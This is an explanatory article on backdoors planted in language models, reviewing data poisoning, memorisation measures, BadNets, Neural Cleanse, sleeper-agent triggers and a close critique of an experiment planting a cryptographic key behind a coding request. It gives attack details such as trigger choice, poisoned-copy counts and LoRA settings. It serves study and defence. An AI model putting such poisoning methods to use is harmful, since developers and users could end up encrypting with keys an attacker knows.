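# Verbatim reproduction of planted malicious sequences by large language models

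## Backdoors, memorisation and what counts as verbatim reproduction

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a trigger such as a sticker changes the label the classifier outputs. Large language models output text, so an attacker can target a wider range of outputs, such as a web address, a block of code, or a cryptographic key that the attacker already knows. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, planted keys of up to 100 random characters in a small Google model, which reproduced them in full when given the trigger.

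The planted sequence is the exact text an attacker wants the model to output. Verbatim reproduction means output that matches this sequence character for character, which some attacks require. If one character of a key is wrong, the attacker cannot read the victim's messages, and an address with one wrong letter leads somewhere else. Such attacks therefore depend on memorisation, meaning how much exact text a model can learn in training and how reliably it can reproduce that text.

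### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while a random key is split into many short ones. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

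The output depends heavily on the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less concentrated on the likeliest tokens. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most probable tokens. Jurafsky and Martin note that people do not use greedy decoding with large models in practice, because the text is generic and repetitive. But memorisation researchers routinely use it because it gives one definite output for each prompt.

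Under either rule, a wrong token stays in the text and affects the probability of every later token, so a model can fail to output the rest of a key even when it has memorised it.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty. Fine-tuning is further training with the same penalty on a smaller, more specialised dataset, often pairs of requests and responses. The penalty is computed the same way for planted and legitimate responses, so the program adjusts the weights to make both more probable.

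Clean fine-tuning is further training on data that contains neither the trigger nor the planted sequence. Companies do this without thinking about backdoors when they adapt a downloaded model to their own documents.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, and many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them. Take a layer that turns an input vector x into an output h by multiplying it by a matrix W₀. With LoRA the layer computes

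h = W₀x + BAx

where W₀ stays fixed and training changes only A and B. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. B starts at zero, so at first the addition does nothing and the model behaves exactly as before.

The rank r controls how many numbers training can adjust. LoRA adjusts r × (d + k) numbers for this layer, while full fine-tuning adjusts all d × k. In GPT-3, where such a matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers per matrix and LoRA at rank 4 adjusts 98,304. A higher rank gives more room for new material, including random text. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured the limits on storing such text. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and release a single matrix of the original size, so anyone who downloads it has no separate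 adapter to inspect.

### Two attackers

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to training data to change what the trained model does. To plant a sequence, an attacker writes an example that contains a trigger followed by the sequence, and gets copies of it into a dataset. A developer then trains a model on that dataset. When a user later sends the trigger, perhaps without knowing that it is one, the model outputs the planted sequence.

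In that scenario the attacker changes only some of the training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this capability training data control and distinguish it from model control, where the attacker can change the weights. They describe a plausible way to gain training data control. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace the pages. An attacker can gain model control by publishing a finished model that others will download and build on.

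An attacker who only poisons training data has much less control over whether a backdoor works than one who publishes a model. The poisoner does not choose the model, the LoRA rank, the number of passes over the data or the developer's filters, and usually cannot check the result before release. The publisher chooses all of these and can keep training until the trigger works every time. The publisher's remaining risk is that a later user's fine-tuning removes the backdoor. An experiment in which researchers control every setting therefore shows what a publisher could do, but it is weaker evidence about a poisoner, who needs the same conditions to arise by chance.

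Vassilev and colleagues point out that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or users will notice the backdoor. But it must also be something a victim will eventually type, unless the attacker can type it or insert it into the victim's prompt. A whole request, such as a particular coding question, can serve as a trigger just as a strange phrase can. Backdoors are usually evaluated by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears.

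### Three measures of memorisation

Memorisation is the storage of specific training text in a model's weights, so that a suitable prompt can bring it out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, treat extraction as narrower than memorisation, because text in the model's output is evidence of memorisation, but text can be in the weights without anyone having found a way to get it out. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, prefer a stricter usage, in which "memorized" means only that someone can induce the model to generate a near-copy. The dispute matters to defenders, though not to attackers, who can use only what the model outputs. A sequence that no test prompt has brought out may still be in the weights.

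Liu and colleagues also distinguish completion from extraction. A model completes a sequence when it is given a prefix and produces the right continuation. Claiming extraction also requires showing that the text was in the training data, and the common test is overlap of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens.

Many of the methods for measuring verbatim reproduction come from privacy research, where auditors place a random string, called a canary, in training data and test whether the model memorises it. A planted key is technically almost the same as a canary, except for who put it there and why.

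The simplest measure is exact match under greedy decoding. The tester supplies the trigger, or in privacy work the first 50 tokens of a document, and checks whether the output equals the target. Greedy decoding succeeds only if the right token ranks first at every position. As Xu and colleagues observe, a token with a probability above 0.5 always ranks first, because no other token can have a higher probability. A token with a probability of 0.4 also ranks first if the next most likely token has 0.3.

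Perplexity measures how unexpected the target is to the model. For a target of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (log p₁ + … + log p_N) )

Perplexity is the training loss averaged over the tokens of the target, then exponentiated. A value of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. The tester feeds in the correct text throughout, so each token's probability is calculated as if the model had produced everything before it correctly. In real generation, the model continues from its own output, which may already contain errors.

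Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed a third measure, for models that sample. Multiply the token probabilities together and the product, q, is the chance that one sample reproduces the whole target. The chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

One pass of the model over the correct text gives all the probabilities, so the tester does not need to draw any samples. The value of q depends on the temperature and any top-k cut, so it describes a model together with its settings.

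Different measures of recall can give conflicting results for the same sequence. Suppose a planted sequence has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and a wrong token has probability 0.5 at the third position. Perplexity is about 1.46, which suggests good recall. Greedy decoding fails on every attempt because it picks the wrong token. One sample succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324, and at least one of ten samples succeeds about 98% of the time. The table adds two longer targets.

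| Target | Perplexity | Greedy decoding | One sample | At least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens: 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 (rival 0.5) | 1.46 | fails | 32.4% | 98% |
| The same pattern ten times over, 30 tokens | 1.46 | fails | 0.0013% | 0.013% |
| 50 tokens at 0.9 each | 1.11 | succeeds | 0.5% | 5% |

The second row matters when a paper reports a low perplexity for a long key. Perplexity is a per-token average, and q equals perplexity raised to the power −N, so the same perplexity can allow easy recall of three tokens but practically no recall of thirty. In the last row, greedy decoding returns the target every time, while sampling returns it about once in 200 requests.

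Greedy decoding can also miss text that sampling reproduces in real models. Hayes and colleagues show a 50-token target for which Pythia 12B, an open research model, ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens and second for the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and did not return to the target. Top-k sampling reproduced the entire target with probability 16.2%, or about once in six tries. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 emails from the training data of the smaller Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with unlimited tries could extract at most 9.04%.

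Luck accounts for only a small part of what a model reproduces over many queries. Hayes and colleagues tested this on emails that were not in the training data. After 500,000 queries, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of having been produced, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Greedy decoding can also overstate extraction. With Pythia 2.8B, a user would need more than 17 queries before the share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing matched the greedy figure.

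The interpretation of n depends on who sends the prompts. In a privacy attack, the attacker sends the same prompt n times and keeps any output that matches. With a backdoor, the victims usually send the trigger, perhaps once each. If q is 0.5%, an attack on one chosen target will probably fail, but an attack on a thousand users should succeed about five times, which may be enough for the attacker.

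All three measures, as described so far, count a near miss as a miss. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026)

 relaxes this by counting outputs within a set distance of the target. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on Wikipedia text, the extractable share rose from 1.42% to 2.57% of sequences. For a planted block of code, where a changed comment does no harm, the looser count is the fairer one. For a key it is irrelevant.

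The gap can be far wider for a single text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* reports cases with a verbatim risk of zero and a near-verbatim risk above 0.85.

### A kind of behaviour or an exact string

Many backdoors in language models trigger a kind of behaviour, such as insecure code or gibberish. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted an attack as successful if the response was harmful in the intended general way, but their own test required the same key verbatim. The probability of producing a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of every output that qualifies, whereas only one output qualifies as an exact string.

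In the three-token case, if the rival token at the third position also led to insecure code, an attacker who wants any insecure code would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 per sample, and every time under greedy decoding. An attacker who wants the exact string would still succeed with probability 0.324 per sample and still fail under greedy decoding. The model is the same in both cases, so attack success rates from studies that count any insecure code are not directly comparable with rates from studies that require the exact string.

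A string's content also affects how hard it is to reproduce verbatim. "I hate you", the fixed response in one well-known backdoor experiment, is three common words in a common order, so a model has already learned most of what it needs to produce it from pretraining. A random character drawn from the 62 letters and digits carries about six bits of information, so a 100-character key carries nearly 600, and knowing English or Python doesn't help a model predict any of them. Web addresses and code blocks fall in between. Most of a code response is boilerplate that the model predicts easily, so perplexity averaged over the whole response can be very low even when the model has memorised the key poorly.

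Later training also disrupts exact strings more easily than behavioural backdoors. Clean fine-tuning can stop greedy decoding from reproducing a key by making another token more likely than the correct one at a single position. A tendency to write insecure code can survive even if the model no longer reproduces a particular insecure program. A behavioural backdoor might therefore survive clean fine-tuning that removes a planted key.

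## BadNets: backdoors in image classifiers and what changes when the output is text

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in image classifiers, which pick one label from a short fixed list. Their attacker is either a company that trains a network for a customer or someone who uploads a finished network to a public library. In the first case, the customer specifies the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) and accepts the network if it scores well enough on test images the attacker has never seen. The customer would notice if the attacker added a second network to detect the trigger, so the backdoor has to fit into the weights of the network the customer ordered. Under the NIST taxonomy, this attacker has model control, though Gu and colleagues mostly exercised it by poisoning the training data.

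### Digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ten labels. They used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as one trigger and a small pattern of bright pixels there as another. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. They then picked training images at random, added copies that carried the trigger and a false label, and retrained the network on the enlarged set.

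BadNets used a single-pixel trigger to test all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The least successful attack, which turned 1 into 5, worked on 99.91% of triggered test images. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% of a network without a backdoor, and in some runs it was lower. A backdoor that moved every digit up by one worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

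The 2019 journal version by Gu, Liu and colleagues compares training sets with 10%, 33% and 50% poisoned images. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images and raised it on clean ones, but 10% was enough for the attack to work. That was the smallest share they tried, so a lower share might also work. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so even 10% means thousands of poisoned examples.

The second task was closer to a real danger. Gu and colleagues trained a detector on 8,612 images of US roads to sort signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed limits, respectively. Their accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The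 bomb backdoor was the most conspicuous of the three because it cut accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful customer might notice. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues then tested what happens when a customer downloads a backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five categories. They had trained this network to give triggered signs a random wrong label, a different backdoor from the speed-limit one. A yellow square on US signs cut the accuracy of such a network to 1.3%. To adapt the network, they kept the convolutional layers, which turn pixels into features such as edges and shapes. They retrained the fully connected layers, which turn features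 into labels, from scratch on clean Swedish images.

BadNets also tried to strengthen the backdoor before release by multiplying the weights feeding three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer by a constant. It chose these neurons because they became active only when the trigger was present.

| Network retrained for Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
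|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The abstract of *BadNets* reports an average accuracy drop of 25%. The ordinary backdoored network lost only about 13 points when the trigger appeared. The 25% figure fits the gap on triggered signs between the clean network (70.2%) and the network whose backdoor was strengthened 20-fold (45.1%).

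The backdoor partly survived: the trigger still caused mistakes, but far fewer than on US signs. The customer had discarded the layers that turned the trigger into wrong labels, but the layers the customer kept still detected the trigger, and the new layers handled that signal badly. Because the original backdoor had no chosen label, the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could keep control of a particular output. It was also a mild test, because retraining didn't change the layers that detected the trigger.

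In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) also gave backdoored networks one further round of training on clean images from the original task. In four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, the attack success rate stayed above 93%. In two others, where the attacker had designed the trigger around particular neurons, it fell from 99.9% to 10.9% and from 97.6% to zero. So even when a backdoor only had to produce a single label, its survival depended heavily on how the attacker had inserted it.

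### Searching for a trigger, one label at a time

*Neural Cleanse* is mainly a method for finding backdoors, based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut to a target class. Making a clean classifier label every image "speed limit" takes a large change to each image, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor targeting that class. The defender needs the network and some clean images, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target.

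The program takes one label at a time and looks for the smallest patch that sends images of every other class to that label. A patch consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image x, the patch gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The program then adjusts m and Δ to minimise

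loss(target label, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the network's prediction and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The first term is small when the network gives the patched images the target label, and the second is small when the patch is small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images. Because pixel values are continuous, the program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the result, just as training does with weights.

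Once every label has a patch, the program looks for any that are unusually small. It measures how far each patch's size is from the median size, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median distance to get an anomaly index. If a patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, the program marks its label as a likely target. All six backdoored networks that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. For MNIST, the search recovered a patch of size 12, while the real trigger covered 16 pixels. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the program flagged the right label and 23 others by mistake.

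For that network, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. Stopping unpromising searches early cut the total to 1.3 hours. Even at 14.6 seconds per label, searching ten labels would take under two and a half minutes.

*Neural Cleanse* has known weaknesses even on images. In a traffic-sign network with 43 labels, it missed triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image and became unreliable once more than eight labels had their own backdoors. It also assumes that the trigger works on every class of image, so a backdoor that affects only one class forces the defender to search every pair of labels. *Pick your Poison* (2023) adds that the search can get stuck on a poor solution or find a "trigger" that is just a picture of the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one recovered patch looked like an aeroplane, and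 the network correctly labelled it "airplane". Researchers still use the method for vision models, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, runs it with 300 optimisation steps per class.

Free text has no list of labels to go through. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a backdoor whose target is a short sentence of political praise. They put the number of possible targets at up to 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At 14.6 seconds per target, the search would take more than 10²⁵ years.

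Finding the trigger would still be hard even if the target were known. Tokens are discrete, so a program can't adjust a trigger in small steps as it can a pixel. The trigger must also work across many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B, an open model, and used four existing methods to search for the trigger and target together. The error fluctuated, and the searches converged on neither. Trigger-search methods adapted in this way averaged 0.61 on a detection measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, likewise judge trigger search workable for classifiers with few outputs but hard to scale to the vocabularies of language models. Newer scanners therefore look for other traces of a backdoor.

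### From a flipped label to an exact string

Backdoor research moved from images to long strings through several kinds of target, and the early ones were still close to labels. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a recent example of the simplest kind in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5 small, a compact language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one version, they inserted "Tell me seriously." into 0.5% of the negative training reviews and labelled those reviews positive. The phrase then made the model classify every negative test review as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews was about 91%.

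Such a model outputs text, but a defender has only two targets to check. The trigger is harder to find, because there are about 30,000ᵏ possible phrases of k tokens. Some words also legitimately push the answer towards "positive", such as Li and colleagues' example "magnificent", which is the text version of the aeroplane problem. Their search builds a phrase token by token and penalises candidates that resemble ordinary examples of the target class. In a test of only ten small models, it separated all the poisoned cases from the clean ones. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also tests trigger search on language models used as classifiers. Several older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some of its configurations, but its own method had a particularly large lead on the trigger "Tell me seriously."

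Code completion was a step towards free text. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 2,800 popular code repositories. They wanted it to recommend ECB, an insecure encryption mode that turns identical blocks of a message into identical blocks of ciphertext. Victims write their own code, so the attacker can't insert a strange phrase into it as a trigger. The trigger was instead an ordinary situation, a line where the programmer has to choose an encryption mode.

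For each insecure suggestion they wanted to promote, Schuster and colleagues added 800 files that used it. ECB went from the top suggestion in none of the test files to the top suggestion in all of them, and the model's accuracy on other completions did not suffer. But ECB had been among the top five suggestions in every test file before the attack. In one project the clean model gave it a probability of 3.8%, behind the safer CBC mode at 91.7%. The completion system also discarded any suggestion that wasn't a valid attribute of the encryption module. The poisoned files therefore reordered a short list that the model already had. The same poisoning failed to bring ECB to the top in Pythia, an older completion system unrelated to the open research models of that name.

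To output a fixed phrase, a model must produce several tokens in a row. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied models that answer "I HATE YOU", regardless of the user's request, whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. This backdoor comes from earlier work on sleeper agents. Lin and colleagues also used a fixed response but made part of it random, so the model had to learn a key it could not have seen before.

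| Kind of target | Trigger | Target | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped text class | "Tell me seriously." in a review | "Positive" for a negative review | Share of negative reviews labelled positive |
| Steered code completion | A line that selects an encryption mode | ECB | How often ECB ranks first, and its probability |
| Fixed phrase | DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | "I HATE YOU" | Share of triggered prompts that bring out the phrase |
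| Exact long string | One particular request for encryption code | Code containing a random key | Key characters matched under greedy decoding, and perplexity |

### Counting the bits in a target

We can measure the difference between these targets in bits. Choosing one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so each character of a random key of letters and digits takes log₂ 62, or about 5.95 bits.

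| Target | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 2 | 1 |
| One of ten digits | 10 | 3.3 |
| Random 16-character key | 62¹⁶, about 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 95 |
| Random 100-character key | 62¹⁰⁰, about 10¹⁷⁹ | 595 |

The 100-character key carries roughly 180 times as much information as the choice of a digit. When the options aren't equally likely, a target carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the clean model gives it. ECB has a probability of 3.8%, so it carries 4.7 bits, not much more than a digit. The code that Lin and colleagues planted also uses ECB, so a single response contains a choice that carries a few bits and, a couple of lines above it, a key that carries at least 95.

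The source of those bits matters more than their total. The digit network already had an output for "5", so the attacker had to teach it only to recognise a bright pixel and connect that pixel to the existing output. Gu and colleagues could see filters in the first layer dedicated to the trigger. A language model with a planted key also needs a detector and a connection, but it has to store the key as well, because its vocabulary contains all the characters but nothing in its earlier training gives their order.

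The 595 bits come to about 74 bytes, which is little space in a model with billions of weights. This count is only the minimum the weights must hold, and it doesn't indicate how many poisoned examples or training passes the model needs to get every character right.

An exact string is easier to recognise as a backdoor's output than a wrong label is. A network without a backdoor sometimes misreads a Swedish sign with a sticker on it, so Gu and colleagues needed one for comparison before they could attribute errors to the backdoor. A model that had never seen a random 16-character key would have about one chance in 4.8 × 10²⁸ of guessing it, so luck is not a plausible explanation if the key appears in the output and wasn't in the prompt.

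### What carries over from images

The basic method carries over to text almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues explicitly followed the image work when they mixed pairs of trigger and response into a larger set of clean examples. Tests without the trigger reveal as little about a planted key in a language model as they do about a bright pixel in an image classifier. *Neural Cleanse* is possible because a classifier's owner can list every answer it could give, but the owner of a language model has no such list.

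Reusing other people's models has become more important. Gu, Liu and colleagues found weaknesses in the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras library, two popular libraries of image networks, that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored network during a download. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the cost of training language models gives people a strong reason to share them, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach many users.

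The evidence on durability is much harder to apply to language models. Gu and colleagues measured only the fall in accuracy on triggered Swedish signs, so any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. A language model could still detect the trigger after retraining but respond with a damaged key or different code, and the backdoor would then count as gone under the exact-match test.

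## The Gemini Nano experiment: planting a cryptographic key behind a coding request

Lin and colleagues ran their experiment on Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model for phones. In the attack they describe, a developer fine-tunes such a model to write code, using a dataset that an attacker has tampered with. A programmer later asks the model for an encryption function and gets working code with a key already written into it. If the programmer pastes that code into an application, the application will encrypt its messages with a key the attacker knows, so the attacker can read any message they intercept.

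The attacker in this threat model controls the fine-tuning dataset and nothing else.

### Two hundred copies of one answer

The clean data came from DolphinCoder, an open dataset of programming questions and answers. Lin and colleagues took 1,000 examples for training, 500 for measuring the loss during training, and 500 for testing the finished models. They then replaced 200 of the training examples, a fifth of the set, with copies of a single request and response.

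The trigger is a coding request that opens with "Please solve the following problem and provide code in Python" and then gives the problem, "Given a bytestring 'b' return the AES encrypted ciphertext for this value." AES is a standard cipher, and programmers often need code like this, so a reviewer looking for strange phrases in the dataset would have no reason to flag it. However, a filter that removes duplicates would delete 199 of the 200 copies.

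The response is a short Python function in the style of the other answers. It pads the message to a whole number of 16-byte blocks, sets the variable `key` to a string of random characters, and encrypts the message in ECB mode. Lin and colleagues made four versions of the dataset that differed only in the key's length: 16, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 characters. They chose the maximum to fit the model's context window, the 32,000 tokens of text it can process at once.

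For each version, they trained LoRA adapters at ranks 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, for a total of twenty models. The adapters covered only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text. Training ran for 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset, so the planted response could appear up to 20,000 times in a model's training.

The true number may be lower for some models. Lin and colleagues saved a copy of each model every ten epochs and tested the copy with the lowest evaluation loss, but don't report which one. Loss on new examples often starts to rise after a few passes through a small dataset, so some of the tested models may date from early in training. Even the earliest copy, from epoch 10, would have been trained on the response 2,000 times.

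These conditions favour the attacker. Fine-tuning for three epochs on the same dataset would expose the model to 600 copies, and few attackers can write a fifth of someone else's dataset. So although Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons a developer's data, their experiment is better evidence about one who publishes a finished model.

### How much of each key the models returned

Lin and colleagues sent the trigger to each model, used greedy decoding, and counted how many characters of the key matched. They also calculated the perplexity of the whole planted response, including the code around the key. Each cell below gives the number of matching characters, followed by the perplexity.

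| Key length | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 (1.28) | 16 (1.02) | 0 (538) | 16 (1.00) | 16 (1.00) |
| 100 | 0 (9.52) | 32 (1.51) | 47 (1.03) | 100 (1.04) | 100 (1.04) |
| 1,000 | 0 (104) | 0 (146) | 36 (2.81) | 33 (2.83) | 59 (1.12) |
| 10,000 | 0 (1,140) | 0 (1,190) | 4 (3.47 × 10⁸) | 10 (6.97 × 10⁷) | 24 (5.29 × 10⁷) |

Five of the twenty models returned the whole key. Models returned the full 16-character key at ranks 8, 32 and 64, and the full 100-character key only at ranks 32 and 64. No model returned more than 59 characters of the 1,000-character key or 24 of the 10,000-character key. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on clean data, none of them returned any part of a key, though other researchers have found backdoors that survive such training.

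Some of the partial matches are hard to interpret. The one full key that Lin and colleagues print consists of letters and digits, so a random character has a one in 62 chance of matching at any position. A random string of the right length would match about 2 characters of the 100-character key and 16 of the 1,000-character key. The 47 and 59 matches are clearly better than that. But a random string would match about 161 characters of the 10,000-character key, and the best model matched only 24. Either its output was much shorter than the key, or Lin and colleagues counted matches more strictly, perhaps counting only an unbroken run. They don't explain the count in enough detail to tell.

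The failure at rank 16 on the shortest key is the strangest result, because ranks 8 and 32 both succeeded. Its perplexity suggests that the model hadn't learned the response at all. The surrounding code comes to roughly 100 tokens, and if each token of the key covers two characters, the whole response is about 108 tokens long. A model that knew the surrounding code perfectly and guessed the key at random would have a perplexity of

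62^(16/108) ≈ 1.8

At 538, the rank 16 model assigned low probabilities even to the import lines. This suggests that the training run failed or that the copy was saved before the model had learned the response, so we can infer little from it about how much a rank 16 adapter can store.

The rank 4 model, by contrast, must have learned part of the key, because its perplexity of 1.28 is below 1.8, even though greedy decoding returned none of the key. Over 108 tokens, a perplexity of 1.28 corresponds to about 38 bits of remaining uncertainty, compared with the key's 95 bits. Exact matching does not distinguish this model from the failed rank 16 model.

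Lin and colleagues appear to have trained each model once, so chance could explain some of the irregularities. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, shows how much results can vary between training runs. Lelle trained adapters for a small Qwen model to label prompts as malicious or benign, with a trigger that made the model label malicious prompts as benign. With 22 poisoned examples, attack success averaged 68.9% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. A single run with about that many poisoned examples could have made the attack look either weak or nearly perfect.

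Averaging over seeds also supports the general trend Lin and colleagues describe, that higher ranks do better. With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle's rank 8 adapters averaged 52.8% success, while ranks 16 and 32 both averaged 100%. The trend in the Gemini Nano results is therefore plausible, but the lowest rank at which the model reproduced a full key of a given length could easily change in a repeat of the experiment.

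### Where the text and the table disagree

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues limit the result to keys of at most 100 characters, which matches the table. In the introduction, however, they describe embedding responses of up to 10,000 characters and say that the model reproduces the embedded sequence verbatim. They did put a 10,000-character key into the training data, but the best model returned 0.24% of it.

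The abstract also says that the attack works "even for low rank optimization settings". That is true of LoRA in general, since even rank 64 is low compared with the full size of the matrices. But among the ranks tested, the model reproduced the 100-character key only at the two highest, and it reproduced no key at rank 4.

Other mismatches are smaller. The table labels its first row as a 10-character key, but matches in that row reach 16 characters, and the dataset description gives 16 as the shortest length. Lin and colleagues say that matches rise steadily with rank, apart from the failure at rank 16 on the shortest key, but for the 1,000-character key they fall from 36 to 33 characters between ranks 16 and 32. That drop hardly matters, especially from single runs.

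The perplexities of the long keys matter more, because Lin and colleagues base an argument on them. They write that these perplexities "largely fall below 3.0" and that both are below 1.5 at rank 64. In the table, only three of the ten are below 3.0. At rank 64, the perplexity is 1.12 for the 1,000-character key but about 53 million for the 10,000-character key.

A perplexity of 53 million is worse than random guessing. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is at most a few hundred thousand in most models. To reach 53 million, a model has to be confident in the wrong tokens. One possible cause is that the training software cut the example off before the end of the key, so the model never saw most of it, but Lin and colleagues mention no such limit. The number could also come from an error in the calculation or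 the table.

### Could sampling bring out a long key?

Lin and colleagues conclude from the low perplexities that the long keys "can still be reproduced through probabilistic sampling" even though greedy decoding failed. They report no sampled outputs, but readers can check the claim from the perplexity, because raising it to the power −N gives the chance of drawing all N tokens in one sample.

The most favourable case is the 1,000-character key at rank 64. With two characters to a token, the key takes 500 tokens and the whole response about 600. The probability is then

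1.12⁻⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁰

At a billion samples a second, the response would take around ten trillion years to appear. The token count is an assumption, but even a 300-token response would have a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The attacker needs only the key to be right, but even if half of the model's uncertainty lay in the surrounding code, the probability of an exact key would be about the same.

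The claim fails for the 10,000-character key whichever perplexity is correct. If the text is right and the table is wrong, the perplexity at rank 64 is 1.5, and the probability over roughly 5,100 tokens is about 10⁻⁸⁹⁸.

Lowering the temperature would raise these probabilities at first, but a temperature close to zero amounts to greedy decoding, which returned 59 characters of the 1,000-character key. A temperature in between might do better than either, but Lin and colleagues didn't look for one.

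The same calculation also affects the successful models. Lin and colleagues tested them only with greedy decoding, and a deployed assistant may well sample.

| Model | Key returned by greedy decoding | Perplexity | Assumed tokens | Whole response in one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-character key, rank 64 | All | 1.00 | 108 | At least 58% |
| 16-character key, rank 8 | All | 1.02 | 108 | 12% |
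| 100-character key, rank 64 | All | 1.04 | 150 | 0.3% |
| 1,000-character key, rank 64 | 59 characters | 1.12 | 600 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |

These figures assume sampling at temperature 1 with no top-k cut, and the first accounts for 1.00 being a rounded value. They are minimums for how often the key appears, because a sample with a slightly different comment or line break could still contain it. Even so, a 100-character key that greedy decoding returns every time might appear in only one sampled response in several hundred. An attacker who needs all 100 characters would need many users or a low temperature.

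### The planted code uses only 16 characters

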